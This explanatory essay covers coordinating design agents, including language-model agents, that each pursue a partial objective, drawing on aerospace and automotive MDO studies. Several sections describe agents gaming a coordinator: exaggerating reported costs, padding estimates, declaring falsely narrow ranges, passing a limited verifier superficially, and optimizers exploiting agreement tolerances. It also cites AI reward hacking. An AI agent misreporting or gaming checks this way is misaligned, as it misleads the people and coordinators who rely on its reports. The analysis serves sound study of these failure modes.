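# Coordinating AI agents that each own a partial objective without mutual gaming

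## Agents with partial objectives and the designs they share

When several people or programs design something together, each usually pursues a partial objective, which is a goal that covers only part of what makes the whole design good. Whoever pursues that goal is an agent, whether an engineer, a department or a piece of software. Getting a good joint design from such agents is an old problem in engineering. It has come up again since developers began splitting large tasks among language-model agents, which are large language models that work toward a goal over many steps, using tools and messages.

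In the design of an airliner wing, one agent might handle aerodynamics and try to minimize drag, while another handles structure and tries to minimize weight without letting the wing break. At airliner speeds a thin wing has less drag, but a thick one has room for deep spars, which carry the same bending load with less metal. Both agents therefore need a say in the wing's thickness, as well as its span and sweep. A quantity that more than one agent needs is called a shared variable. The agents' work is also linked physically, because air loads bend the wing, which changes the airflow around it and therefore the loads. *Analytical and Computational Properties of Distributed Approaches to MDO* (Alexandrov and Lewis, 2000) describes the two disciplines as exchanging wing shape in one direction and aerodynamic loads in the other. A wing is physically possible only if its shape and loads are consistent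 with each other. This kind of dependence, where a change to one part alters what is best or allowed for another, is called coupling.

*Multipoint High-Fidelity Aerostructural Optimization of a Transport Aircraft Configuration* (Kenway and Martins, 2014) explains why a wing turns out worse when the aerodynamicist finishes the shape before handing it to the structural engineer. An aerodynamic calculation on its own has no model of weight, so it cannot trade thickness, span or sweep against it. It also does not account for how much the structure gains when lift shifts toward the fuselage in the hardest manoeuvres. The structural calculation that follows does not size the metal so that the wing bends into a low-drag shape in cruise.

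Software teams of this kind already exist. In *Engineering.ai*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) put a "Chief Engineer" agent in charge of aerodynamics, structural, acoustic and optimization agents to work on a drone wing. All five agents run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chief assigns tasks and can, for example, tell the structural agent which file holds the loads the aerodynamics agent computed.

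### Why divide a design at all

Multidisciplinary design optimization (MDO) applies numerical optimization to designs that involve several coupled disciplines. It can treat a wing as one problem with many variables, so decomposition, which splits the problem into subproblems for separate agents to solve, is not mathematically necessary. In their survey *Multidisciplinary Design Optimization*, Martins and Lambe argue for decomposition because it suits the way large firms already work. These firms divide a design among groups that may be in different places, rarely talk, and like to keep control of their own methods and expertise. Martins and Lambe doubt that decomposition is faster. They know of no comparison between decomposition algorithms for nonlinear problems and the best general-purpose algorithms, and they would expect the general-purpose ones to be faster.

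Parallel work can still reduce wall-clock time. An aerodynamics program may take ten times as long per run as a structural one. If a single optimizer calls both equally often, the structural processors are idle most of the time. Under decomposition, the structures agent can keep improving its own part while the aerodynamics program runs.

Size matters more for language-model agents because a model can take in only so much text at once. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems* (2026) lists that limit among the reasons for dividing scientific work, along with specialization and the ease of replacing one agent without disturbing the rest. It also lists robustness, on the grounds that a failure in one agent does not compromise the whole workflow. That seems too optimistic for a coupled design, where a structures agent that receives the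 wrong loads will size the wing incorrectly.

Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, compare a team of agents to a construction crew, which spends more in total than a single builder but completes work that one builder would finish slowly or not at all. They grant that a simple task, such as changing a light bulb, doesn't need a crew. The case for a team weakens further when the budget is fixed. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that multi-agent structure did no better than a single frozen agent when both spent the same amount on running the model, in tests that included online shopping and household tasks in a text world. *RocketAgent* (2026) uses one agent to design the whole thrust chamber of a liquid-fuelled rocket, including its interdependent cooling, injector and structure.

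### Three ways to fail

A divided team can keep changing the design without settling on one. Even if every agent is honest, the team can settle on a worse design than it could have had. Or one agent can gain at the others' expense by gaming, which means improving its own score or share by misreporting or by passing a check without meeting the check's purpose. These problems have different solutions, so it matters which one has occurred.

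Failure to settle is easiest to see when agents share a variable. If both wing agents can set the thickness, one makes the wing thin, the other makes it thick again, and the cycle repeats. Martins and Ning, in the textbook chapter *Multidisciplinary Design Optimization*, point out that giving the variable to one discipline stops the cycle, but probably at a value that violates the other discipline's constraints. Agents can also fail to settle when each controls a separate variable. Suppose agent A always does best by setting x to twice y, and agent B by setting y to twice x. Neither would move from x = y = 0, but if x starts at 1 and they take turns, B sets y to 2, A sets x to 4, B sets y to 8, and the values keep growing without end.

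A state like x = y = 0 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can improve its own objective by changing only its own part. Panchal (2011), in *Equilibrium Design Problems in Complex Systems Realization*, separates the question of whether designers will reach an equilibrium from the question of whether that equilibrium is any good. A small example shows how an equilibrium can be easy to reach but still bad.

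Agent A picks x to minimize (x − 2)² + 2y, and agent B picks y to minimize (y − 2)² + 2x. A has no control over y, so its best choice is x = 2 whatever B does. By the same argument, B picks y = 2. Each objective then equals 0 + 4 = 4, whereas at x = y = 1 each would equal 1 + 2 = 3. Both agents do worse than they could even though they settled at once and neither cheated, so an audit for misconduct would not reveal the problem.

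Unlike (2, 2), the point (1, 1) lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of designs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. But (1, 1) is not an equilibrium, because A could move back to x = 2 and cut its own cost from 3 to 2, which would raise B's from 3 to 5. So even if the agents are shown the better design, they need some mechanism to keep them there.

One remedy is to change the objectives. A's objective omits the effect of x on B, and each unit of x makes B worse off by 2. Adding 2x to A's objective means that A minimizes (x − 2)² + 2x and chooses x = 1. The added term is a correction, meaning a term that accounts for how an agent's changes affect the other parts. Ilin and Richtárik explain why corrections are useful even with a global check. The check can reject a harmful proposal, but the agent doesn't learn from the rejection what to try next, whereas a correction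 changes how the agent ranks its own candidates.

In Panchal's own example, one designer chooses x₁ to maximize x₁x₂ − x₁³, and the other chooses x₂ to maximize x₁x₂ − x₂³, with both variables between 0 and 1. There are two equilibria, at (0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3). If both variables start at 0.1 and each designer repeatedly chooses the best response to the other's value, they reach the better equilibrium, where each gets 2/27. At (2/3, 2/3), each would get 4/27, twice as much.

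This kind of failure can occur even when agents share a goal. Suppose two agents each size one part of a spar, and the parts can carry loads x and y, which must total at least 2. The first part weighs two units per unit of load and the second weighs one, and both agents want to minimize the total weight, 2x + y. At (1, 1) the weight is 3. Neither agent can lighten its own part without making the spar too weak, and neither gains by making its part heavier, so both stop. The design (0, 2) weighs only 2, but reaching it requires changing both parts at once. Martins and Ning describe the same problem for disciplines that optimize in sequence, where a better design exists but can only be reached by changing both variables together.

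### One optimizer or many

A single optimizer controlling both parts would find (0, 2) directly. If it minimized the sum of A's and B's costs, it would find (1, 1). Kenway and Martins used a single optimizer to design the wing of a long-range airliner, with 476 variables covering the wing's outline, airfoil shapes and structural thickness. Minimizing takeoff weight reduced it by 4.2 percent and fuel burn by 6.6 percent. Minimizing fuel burn instead reduced it by 11.2 percent, with no significant change in takeoff weight. This approach removes the need for negotiation between disciplines over the wing, but someone still has to choose the objective.

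Alfaris's MIT lecture *Decomposition and Coupling* (2010) distinguishes distributed analysis, in which specialist programs calculate the consequences of choices made by a single optimizer, from distributed design, in which the specialists make choices too. Even in distributed analysis, two programs may each need the other's output. The usual solution is to give each program a provisional copy of what it needs and add a consistency constraint, which requires all copies to agree in the end. For instance, the structural program starts from assumed loads, and the wing is finished only when these equal the loads that the aerodynamics program computes. In a small numerical example by Alfaris, breaking this loop with provisional copies cut the solution time from 4.8 seconds to 0.45. In distributed design, the agents may also hold copies of the thickness, and those have to agree as well.

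A constraint also has a Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the best achievable objective changes as the constraint is relaxed. If the spar had to carry a load of 1 instead of 2, its least possible weight would fall from 2 to 1, so the multiplier is 1 unit of weight per unit of load. A coordinator who knew this figure could tell the other agents how much weight they would save by reducing the spar's load, without taking over the spar's design. Optimization software also uses multipliers to choose its steps and to check whether it has reached a solution.

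In *Analytical and Computational Aspects of Collaborative Optimization for Multidisciplinary Design*, Alexandrov and Lewis (2002) distinguish autonomy of implementation, where each discipline can build its software separately, from autonomy of execution, where each can also run its calculations, and ideally its design work, separately. They examined schemes that hide each discipline's private variables from the coordinator, including collaborative optimization, in which the disciplines only try to match targets set from above. Under these schemes, the coordinator faces a problem that standard algorithms cannot solve reliably, and in some versions the Lagrange multipliers do not exist. Alexandrov and Lewis conjecture that no formulation may offer both complete autonomy and an efficient, reliable solution, based on a close analysis of particular schemes and on deliberately tiny test problems.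 They favour distributed analysis, where the disciplines keep their own programs but give up the design decisions.

### Gaming, with or without intent

Any coordinator depends on what the agents report, so an agent may gain by misreporting. In the example of A and B, a coordinator that chooses x and y to minimize the sum of the reported costs picks (1, 1) if both agents report honestly, and each agent's cost is 3. If A instead triples its reported cost of departing from x = 2, giving 3(x − 2)² in place of (x − 2)², the coordinator sets x to 5/3. A's true cost falls to about 2.1 and B's rises to about 4.3. If B exaggerates in the same way, both variables end at 5/3 and each agent's true cost is about 3.4, which is worse than under mutual honesty but still better than the 4 each incurs without a coordinator.

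That was a false report. A common kind is padding, which means overstating how much one expects to need in order to leave room for later negotiation. Aerospace engineers do this too.

An agent can pass a check superficially without stating anything false. A verifier is a program, model or person that decides whether to accept a piece of work. Suppose the verifier for the wing tests it under five load cases. A structures agent scored on low weight will remove metal wherever none of the five cases requires it, including places that a sixth case would have stressed. Every number the agent reports is correct and the wing passes, but it may fail in flight. Checking the agent's figures against an independent source would catch A's exaggeration above, but not this flaw, which is in the choice of tests.

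Agents can game a score or make false reports without wanting to deceive anyone. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how AI models exploit flaws in their reward signals, and argues that this behaviour is more than a simple bug. A usable score reduces a complex goal to one or two numbers, so good work and bad work can earn the same score, and strong optimization then finds whichever is easier to produce. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), named after the law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, gives the standard example of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle endlessly collecting checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. False reports can arise in the same way. If an agent's reward grows with its share of a mass budget, training will push its requests upward, whether or not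 the agent represents them as false.

Four questions help to show which of these problems a given team is open to. The first is what each agent optimizes. For A and B at (2, 2), the whole problem was what their objectives left out. The second is what each agent reports to the others. A current value, a price and an estimate of need carry different information and leave different amounts of room for exaggeration. The third is who checks the result, and against what. The fourth is what an agent would gain by misreporting or by passing the check superficially. When the coordinator accepted A's report without checking it, A gained about 0.9 and B lost about 1.3.

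## Designing in turns: rework in car development and Toyota's alternative

The simplest way to coordinate a design divided between agents is to take turns. One agent optimizes its part against the other's latest design, then the other does the same. Engineers call this fixed-point iteration because it ends at a design that another round would not change. *Evaluation of Multidisciplinary Optimization (MDO) Techniques Applied to a Reusable Launch Vehicle* (Brown, 2004) describes it as the aerospace industry's traditional way of getting disciplines to agree. Each agent needs only the others' current values, and none needs an objective for the whole design.

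Whether the turns ever end depends on how strongly each agent reacts to the other. Suppose agent A always does best by setting x = 1 + ay, and agent B by setting y = 1 + bx. If a and b are both 0.5 and y starts at 0, A sets x to 1, B sets y to 1.5, A moves to 1.75, B to 1.875 and A to 1.9375. Both values approach 2, where neither agent can do better by changing its value. A's choices fall short of 2 by 1, then 0.25, then 0.0625, so each full round cuts the error to a quarter.

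If a and b are both 1.2 and y again starts at 0, A sets x to 1, then 3.64, then 7.44. An equilibrium still exists at x = y = −5, but the distance from it grows by 44 percent each round.

If y is off by some amount, A's reply is off by a times that amount, and B's next reply is off by ab times that amount. Each full round therefore multiplies the error by ab, which is 0.25 in the first case and 1.44 in the second. Turn-taking converges when ab lies between −1 and 1, so the values can still settle when one agent overreacts, if its partner reacts weakly enough. For example, with a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, ab is 0.6.

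One remedy is for each agent to move only part of the way towards the value it wants, which engineers call relaxation. It works when the agents overshoot. With a = 1.2 and b = −1.2, full replies swing past the equilibrium by more each round, whereas half-steps roughly halve the error each round. But with a and b both at 1.2, half-steps only slow the error's growth from 44 percent a round to about 14 percent. When Brown tried relaxation on a rocket design, it slightly widened the range of starting points that led to a solution, but sometimes made the run much longer.

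*A study of convergence in decentralized design* (2003) and its successors generalize such conditions. The 2003 paper borrows from game theory and from the cobweb model, which economists use for markets where farmers plant according to last year's price. *Convergence and stability in distributed design of large systems* (2004) extends the conditions to any system of agents with quadratic objectives. A quadratic objective produces a straight-line reply like 1 + ay, so with many agents a matrix of such coefficients replaces the single product ab.

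Most engineering objectives are not quadratic. *Equilibrium stability in decentralized design systems* (2005) uses nonlinear control theory to study stability in these cases, with a pressure vessel as the example. Close to an equilibrium, the slopes of the reply curves usually take the place of a and b. In Panchal's two-designer example, each designer's best reply to the other's value v is √(v/3). At the better equilibrium, (1/3, 1/3), the slope of that curve is 0.5, so small errors shrink to a quarter each round. Near the other equilibrium, (0, 0), the slope grows without limit, and designers who start at even tiny positive values move away from it.

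All of this assumes that the agents report their true current values. A later section describes how engineers who pad their estimates change the iteration itself.

### Counting the rework

A real project has dozens of tasks, and its managers want to know how much work the rounds will take. Smith and Eppinger (1995), in *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, track unfinished work instead of design variables. They assume that all the coupled tasks proceed at once, and that work on one task makes a fixed fraction of the work on another out of date. These fractions form the work transformation matrix. In their small camera example below, each column gives the share of the other parts' design work that the team must repeat after completely redesigning one part.

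| Work to repeat | Shutter redesigned | Viewfinder redesigned | Body redesigned | Film mechanism redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutter | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Viewfinder | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Body | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Film mechanism | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the first stage, the team designs everything once. The team must then repeat 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.9 of the original work on the viewfinder and 0.4 of it on the film mechanism. This rework creates more rework in each later stage. By the end, the viewfinder has taken about 3.8 times its original work and the film mechanism about 2.4 times.

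After a few stages, each task's share of the remaining work stops changing, and each stage leaves about 67 percent as much work as the one before. This factor, 0.674, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a particular pattern, here a mix of unfinished work, without changing its proportions. The remaining work shrinks toward zero if the largest eigenvalue is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. If every fraction in the table were 50 percent larger, the largest eigenvalue would be 1.01 and the team would never finish the camera, even though no part would require redoing more than three quarters of the work on any other.

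The two-agent condition is a special case, because a matrix whose only nonzero entries are a and b, both positive and off the diagonal, has √(ab) as its largest eigenvalue, which is below 1 exactly when ab is. Smith and Eppinger interpret failure to converge as a sign that the specifications have no feasible solution or that the designers won't compromise. They think this is unlikely in firms that encourage collaboration, but it is much more likely among agents whose scores cover only their own parts.

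Smith and Eppinger then applied the method to brake design at General Motors, where 28 of more than 100 design parameters formed a tightly coupled block. Engineers rated each dependency as strong, medium or weak, which became 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05 in the model. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue consisted mainly of the car's deceleration rate and the force on the pedal, which together make up the problem of stopping distance. By the model's estimate, those two parameters took 7.2 and 5.9 times their original work. The engineers had believed that noise, pulsation and lining wear were driving their repeated redesigns.

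General Motors already had a good simulation of stopping distance, so those repeats were quick. The next pattern concerned heat and cooling, which affect noise, pulsation and wear. Engineers relied on slow physical tests there, so the brake group started a large effort to model heat. The calculation showed where repeats would be concentrated, but only people who knew the tools could tell which repeats were slow. It also assumes that rework fractions stay constant during a project, which Smith and Eppinger admit is hard to defend empirically.

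### Solved problems that reopen

The matrix also assumes that every task has the others' latest results at every stage, which is often false in car development. *Information hiding in product development* (Yassine, Joglekar and colleagues, 2003) studied projects in which the number of open problems falls, rises and falls again, a pattern it calls design churn. One manager at a car company said, "We just churn and chase our tails."

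The case studied is the design of a car's interior. Stylists are responsible for how the surfaces look, and engineers for whether the parts fit, work and can go into production. At a weekly meeting, the engineers tell the stylists which features are infeasible. But the stylists scan their clay model and send the engineers the new surfaces only about every six weeks. In between, the engineers are fitting parts to a surface that the stylists have already changed.

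As an invented example, suppose the engineers start with 20 open issues and close a third of those remaining each week, while the stylists' changes create three new issues a week that the engineers can't yet see. After six weeks, fewer than two issues seem to be left. Then the scan arrives with 18 more, which brings the count back to about 20. If the stylists sent their changes weekly, the count would fall to about 10 in the same six weeks, and nobody would think the job was nearly done.

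To model this, Yassine and colleagues divide the unfinished work into the engineers' share, the stylists' share, and changes that the stylists have finished but not sent. For an ordinary week, one matrix describes how the engineers' and stylists' work creates more work while the unsent changes accumulate. Every sixth week, the stylists send the accumulated changes to the engineers, and another matrix describes that week. Multiplying the weekly matrices gives a matrix for the six-week cycle, and the project converges if all of that matrix's eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1. When the largest magnitude is exactly 1, problems can circulate from task to task forever.

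The matrices came from a survey of the company's stylists and engineers about ten interior components. The largest weekly eigenvalue was 0.9943, so the slowest-shrinking mix of open issues would still have about three quarters of its original size after 52 weeks, roughly all the time the company allows. The simulated project missed its deadline even though nobody outside it changed the requirements. The instrument panel had the most open issues throughout.

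Yassine and colleagues tested several remedies in the model:

- Extra staff effort on the instrument panel, door trim and centre console, the three most troublesome components, sped up convergence. Effort elsewhere could be worthless: for the overhead system, working faster than a very low threshold made no difference to the whole.
- Removing the weak dependencies of those three components on the engineering side also helped. In practice this might mean a more modular design, or telling a group to ignore low-priority feedback.
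- Sending surfaces more often helped steadily as the interval shrank. A six-week interval took about 10 percent more total work than a weekly one.
- Sending frequent updates only to the three troublesome components, and leaving the rest on six weeks, did better than speeding up the updates for everyone.

The last result is surprising because it means some components do better with older information. It fits Yassine and colleagues' warning elsewhere in the paper that feedback can arrive faster than a team can absorb it, creating more rework than the team can handle. Ignoring feedback is the riskier remedy because it reduces the count of open issues even if the dependency wasn't actually weak, in which case the problem is still there when the parts come together.

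The model's results matched what engineers at the company had noticed, including an instrument panel that was always behind schedule. The model did not reproduce the project's actual history. It leaves out management's changes of mind about what the car should be, which participants considered a critical source of their difficulties. So the study makes a good case that delayed information is enough to cause churn, but a weaker case that it caused most of the churn at this company.

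The company judged progress by the number of open issues, so engineers who closed issues against an old surface would look ahead of schedule until the next scan, even if everyone reported accurately. A group that wanted to look good at a review could just hold it in the week before the scan.

### The same rocket, with and without a system objective

Even if the rounds converge, the result can be worse than a design made with an objective for the whole. Brown measured how much worse, using the design of a reusable single-stage rocket that had to carry 25,000 pounds to the International Space Station. Three programs shared the work. The propulsion program maximized either the engines' specific impulse (thrust per unit of propellant flow) or their thrust-to-weight ratio. The trajectory program minimized the ratio of liftoff weight to weight in orbit. The weights program minimized dry weight,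 the vehicle's weight without propellant. Brown also judged the whole vehicle by dry weight, but in the turn-taking runs only the weights program minimized it, and that program could not change the other programs' results.

Brown tested eight versions of turn-taking, which varied the propulsion program's objective, the range of engines it could consider, and which program set the mixture ratio (the proportion of oxygen to hydrogen). In the industry's usual arrangement, the propulsion program sets the ratio and maximizes specific impulse within limits that an expert chooses. That version gave a dry weight of about 356,000 pounds. Letting the weights program set the ratio, with no other change, cut the dry weight to 317,000 pounds, the best result of the eight. This is probably because extra hydrogen raises specific impulse but is bulky, so it needs larger, heavier tanks, which the propulsion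 program's objective doesn't include.

A single optimizer that controlled every variable and minimized dry weight reached 305,000 pounds, 14 percent lighter than the usual arrangement and 4 percent lighter than the best turn-taking run. It converged precisely only after Brown fixed two variables at the limits they were approaching. A two-level method called Bi-Level Integrated System Synthesis also reached 305,000 pounds, without this step. The disciplines keep their own design decisions in this method, but a system-level optimizer adjusts how much each of their outputs counts in their objectives.

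Turn-taking was the fastest of these methods, taking 5 to 20 minutes a run, compared with 40 to 50 minutes for the single optimizer and two to three hours for the two-level method. Its programs' results also matched most closely, so a manager who checked only whether the disciplines' numbers matched would have preferred it, even though it produced the heaviest rocket.

The lightest design, at 303,000 pounds, came from collaborative optimization, the subject of the next section, but Brown traced its apparent advantage to disagreement between the programs. The programs did not match their targets exactly, and the coordinating optimizer had found the mismatches that helped its own objective. In Brown's illustration, the target for specific impulse is 440 seconds, but the propulsion program delivers 436 and the trajectory program assumes 445. Each is within about 1 percent of the target, yet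 the trajectory depends on a better engine than the one the propulsion program has designed. In the actual run, some mismatches reached almost 4 percent. A verifier that compared each program with its target and allowed a small tolerance could pass both, whereas comparing the programs with each other would reveal the full 9-second gap.

Brown does not rank the methods based on one problem. He expects turn-taking to remain the best choice for small problems, since engineers can try many configurations and keep the lightest. But to do this, someone has to compare the dry weights, which means applying the system objective by hand after the agents have finished.

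### Exchanging ranges at Toyota

In turn-taking, an agent commits to one design before it knows what the others could accept. Toyota's engineers instead consider sets of alternatives and gradually narrow them to one solution, according to 1999 work by Sobek and others that Yassine and colleagues summarize. This practice is known as set-based concurrent engineering.

In the wing example, where thickness is measured as a percentage of front-to-back width, the aerodynamics agent might accept anything from 9 to 12 percent and the structures agent anything from 11 to 14. If they exchange only their preferred values, the first proposes 9, the second answers 14, and neither learns much about what else the other would accept. Exchanging ranges shows them, after one message each, that the answer lies between 11 and 12. They can then analyse that interval in more detail and narrow it again.

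Sending a range does not by itself stop a runaway. In the earlier equations, x = 1 + ay and y = 1 + bx, let both coefficients be 1.2. If A knows only that y lies between 0 and 4, its best replies run from 1 to 5.8, and B's best replies to those run from 2.2 to 7.96. The range has grown from 4 units wide to 5.76, the same 44 percent as before. It helps if agents declare all the values they can accept, a wider range than the values they like best. If each tolerates a value within 1 of its favourite, x = y = 0 suits both, because each agent's favourite reply to 0 is 1. Agents that insisted on their favourites would leave that point on their first move and never return.

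For the same reason, the method finds a design that nobody objects to, which may not be the best one. Choosing between 11 and 12 percent still requires either an objective for the whole wing or a price on thickness, which a later section covers. The narrowing also has to be binding, because if an agent can go back to values it has ruled out, the work others did within the narrower range is wasted and the churn returns.

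The evidence for the method comes from observation and interviews at Toyota, not from a controlled trial. Toyota differs from its competitors in many ways, so its success cannot show how much this practice contributes. Yassine and colleagues note that research on the method doesn't focus on when churn could occur, though they think its models could be extended to study the question. The method's cost is clearer than its benefit. A team that keeps three door designs alive until the prototypes are ready pays for three sets of prototypes and throws two away, which is worthwhile only if late rework would have cost more.

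An agent could game the exchange by declaring a range narrower than its real one. If the structures agent prefers a thick wing and has guessed that aerodynamics will go up to 12 percent, it can declare 12 to 14. The only common value is then 12, its favorite of the values both can accept. The aerodynamics agent can do the same by declaring 9 to 11. If both do it, the declared ranges don't overlap, and the team concludes that no wing is possible when any thickness from 11 to 12 percent would have worked.

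Guessing wrong is therefore risky, which discourages the trick a little, but asking for reasons is a better protection. A coordinator can pick 11.5 percent and ask the structures agent for the calculation that rules it out. An agent that could really build that wing would have to falsify the calculation. This works for strength or drag, but less well for a stylist who says that no dashboard deeper than a certain figure is acceptable, because there is no calculation to ask for.

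## Disciplines told only to match targets: collaborative optimization

Turn-taking has no objective for the whole design. Collaborative optimization assigns that objective to a coordinator, the system-level optimizer, which sets targets for the disciplines. The disciplines give up their own goals and only try to match the targets as closely as their constraints allow. Roth and Kroo, in *Enhanced Collaborative Optimization*, date the method to 1994 and trace it to the needs of the aerospace industry.

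### How the method works

For a wing, the targets cover the shared variables, such as thickness, and whatever each discipline supplies to the other, such as the air loads. Each round has three steps:

1. The system-level optimizer sends out a target s for the shared variables, t₁ for the output of aerodynamics and t₂ for the output of structures.
2. The disciplines work in parallel. Each chooses its own copy of the shared variables, along with its private variables, to minimize the squared distance from its targets. It must satisfy its own constraints but need not hit the targets. It uses the target for the other discipline's output as its input.
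3. Each discipline reports how far it remains from its targets. The system-level optimizer then looks for targets that improve the whole design, under the consistency constraint that every distance must be zero.

In symbols, the aerodynamics discipline chooses its copy σ₁ and its private variables l₁ to minimize ½[(σ₁ − s)² + (a₁ − t₁)²], where a₁ is the output its program computes. The minimum value is its discrepancy, c₁. The system level minimizes the overall objective f(s, t₁, t₂) subject to c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 0.

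Suppose again that aerodynamics can accept a thickness of 9 to 12 percent and structures 11 to 14, and that the overall objective favours a thin wing. If the coordinator asks for 10 percent, aerodynamics matches it and structures returns 11. The coordinator has to raise the target to 11 to bring both distances to zero, but structures never has to explain why it needs 11.

This privacy was much of the method's appeal. Braun, Gage and colleagues (1996), in *Implementation and Performance Issues in Collaborative Optimization*, wanted disciplinary experts to take part in design decisions without having to deal with every local change in other groups. They could also keep their existing programs without major changes. Balling and Wilkinson (1997), in *Execution of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization Approaches on Common Test Problems*, add that a group can revise its model, or even switch to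 a different concept, without disrupting the procedure. *Collaborative Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Neural Networks* (2021) calls collaborative optimization the design architecture closest to current systems engineering practice. Engineers have used it on launch vehicles, satellite constellations, bridges, railway cars and a scanning optical microscope.

The structures team can also overstate its lower limit, as in the exchange of ranges, because the coordinator never sees the calculation behind it. Overstating the limit doesn't help a program that only minimizes distance from its targets, but it might benefit the people who write the program's constraints.

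### Early tests

Braun and colleagues tested the method on two small problems that a rival method had failed to solve. In the rival method, each discipline works with approximations of the others' constraints. Both problems have quadratic objectives, linear constraints and a parameter that sets the coupling strength. The researchers ran each problem with five coupling strengths and five starting points.

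On the problem with two variables, collaborative optimization found the answer in all 25 runs, taking 12 to 21 system-level iterations, while the rival method needed up to 71. On the problem with six variables and three disciplines, collaborative optimization again succeeded in every run, taking 19 to 22 iterations. The rival method took as many as 203 and stopped at a wrong point in 13 of the 25 runs, including all ten with the strongest coupling. Braun and colleagues cautioned that these results were not a general proof of convergence.

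Counting system-level iterations understates the computation collaborative optimization needs, because every change of targets requires a full optimization in each discipline. Balling and Wilkinson instead counted evaluations of a discipline's model. On a test problem with three disciplines, six versions of collaborative optimization needed about 2,350 to 9,900 evaluations to bring every variable within 0.1 of its best value, while six methods with a single optimizer needed 65 to 946. When they doubled the coupling strength, however, collaborative optimization still worked, while all but two of the other methods failed.

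They also started each method at the correct answer. The single-optimizer methods stopped there, but collaborative optimization moved away and then had to return to it.

### A one-variable problem with no multiplier

Alexandrov and Lewis explain this behaviour with a simple problem, minimizing s for s between 0 and 1. The solution is s = 0. To pose it as collaborative optimization, they make one discipline responsible for s ≥ 0 and another for s ≤ 1.

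The lower-bound discipline returns the nonnegative number closest to the target s. Its discrepancy is therefore 0 when s is 0 or more, and ½s² when s is negative, because it then returns 0. Similarly, the upper-bound discipline has a discrepancy of 0 up to s = 1 and ½(s − 1)² beyond that.

The slope of the lower-bound discrepancy is s for negative targets and 0 for all others. The slope of the upper-bound discrepancy is 0 up to s = 1 and s − 1 beyond. Both slopes are therefore zero at every target that both disciplines can meet. The same happens in any problem of this form. A squared distance can't be negative, so it is at its minimum wherever it equals zero, and a smooth function has zero slope at its minimum.

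Standard optimization software recognizes a constrained minimum by a balance: the slope of the objective, plus each constraint's slope times its Lagrange multiplier, must equal zero. The objective s has a slope of 1, so at the answer the balance would be

1 + λ₁ · 0 + λ₂ · 0 = 0.

No values of λ₁ and λ₂ satisfy this, so no Lagrange multipliers exist.

Treating the multiplier as the rate at which the best s falls when the constraint is loosened leads to the same conclusion. In the original problem, loosening s ≥ 0 to s ≥ −0.01 lowers the best s by 0.01, so the multiplier is 1. If the lower-bound discrepancy may instead be as large as ε, the best s is −√(2ε). It falls by about 0.014 when ε = 0.0001, or 141 per unit of tolerance, and by about 0.0014 when ε = 0.000001, or 1,414 per unit. The rate grows without limit as ε shrinks to zero, so the bound has no finite multiplier when written as a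 squared distance, even though the allowed values of s are the same as before.

Alexandrov and Lewis ran a widely used solver, NPSOL, on this problem from s = 0.001, very close to the answer at s = 0. At that starting point both discrepancies and both slopes are zero, so the problem looks unconstrained and the solver takes a long step downhill, to s = −0.999. The remaining steps move back toward the answer. The tangent to ½s² reaches zero halfway between the current point and the answer, so a step based on the slope covers only half the remaining distance. The solver also raises its penalty weight, which sets how heavily a constraint violation counts against a lower objective, from 4.2 after the first step to 4.7 million after the fourteenth. By then s is −0.014, fourteen times as far from the answer as when the run began.

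Braun and colleagues had already noticed the half-length steps. They replaced "distance equals zero" with "distance is at most zero", which allows the same designs but lets the solver take longer steps. Their test problems then converged, but the change doesn't restore the missing multiplier.

### False stops and impossible improvements

Alexandrov and Lewis's second problem is to minimize ½(a₁² + 10a₂²), where a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of two disciplines. The outputs depend on the private variables l₁ and l₂ through 2a₁ + a₂ = l₁ and a₁ + 2a₂ = l₂. One discipline must satisfy s + l₁ ≤ 1 and the other −s + l₂ ≤ −2, where s is a shared variable. Adding these constraints eliminates s and gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ −1/3, so the outputs cannot both be zero. The minimum is about 0.0505, at a₁ = −10/33 and a₂ = −1/33. The optimizer NPSOL finds this solution in four or five iterations from any starting point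 when applied directly to the original problem.

Under collaborative optimization, the result depends on where the run starts. When s and both output targets started at 1, which neither discipline could match, the solver reached the right answer after several hundred analyses. When all three targets started at −3, which both disciplines could match, it stopped at an objective of 16.46, more than 300 times the true optimum. Every set of targets along the way satisfied the consistency constraints, so a verifier that checked only for agreement would have accepted the result. From a start very close to the answer, the solver stopped at 0.0610, about 20 percent too high. From another nearby start, it stopped at a point that seemed to pass its own test for a minimum, but the slopes there were so close to zero that they were mostly numerical error.

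An obvious remedy is to accept a small discrepancy instead of demanding zero. Alexandrov and Lewis tried six tolerances from both starting points:

| Largest discrepancy allowed | Reported objective, all targets starting at 1 | Reported objective, all targets starting at −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.62 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.0068 | 4.79 |
| 0.001 | 0.0323 | 4.79 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0443 | 4.79 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0485 | 4.79 |
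| 0.000001 | 0.0499 | 4.79 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the first start gives an objective of practically zero, which no real design can achieve. Targets that do this are easy to construct. For example, the system level could set s to 1.5 and both output targets to 0. The first discipline's closest match uses s = 1.4 and an output of −0.2, and the second's uses s = 1.6 and the same output. Each discrepancy is ½(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.025, a quarter of what the tolerance allows. The system level calculates the objective from the targets, so it records 0. With the outputs that the disciplines actually computed, the objective would be 0.22, more than four times the true optimum, and the two disciplines would still be using different values of s.

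An optimizer will use any slack in an agreement check if doing so improves its objective. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and neither discipline has misreported anything. The lightest rocket in Brown's comparison got its apparent advantage in the same way. Alexandrov and Lewis write that loosening the constraints sometimes makes it possible to "solve the wrong problem more easily."

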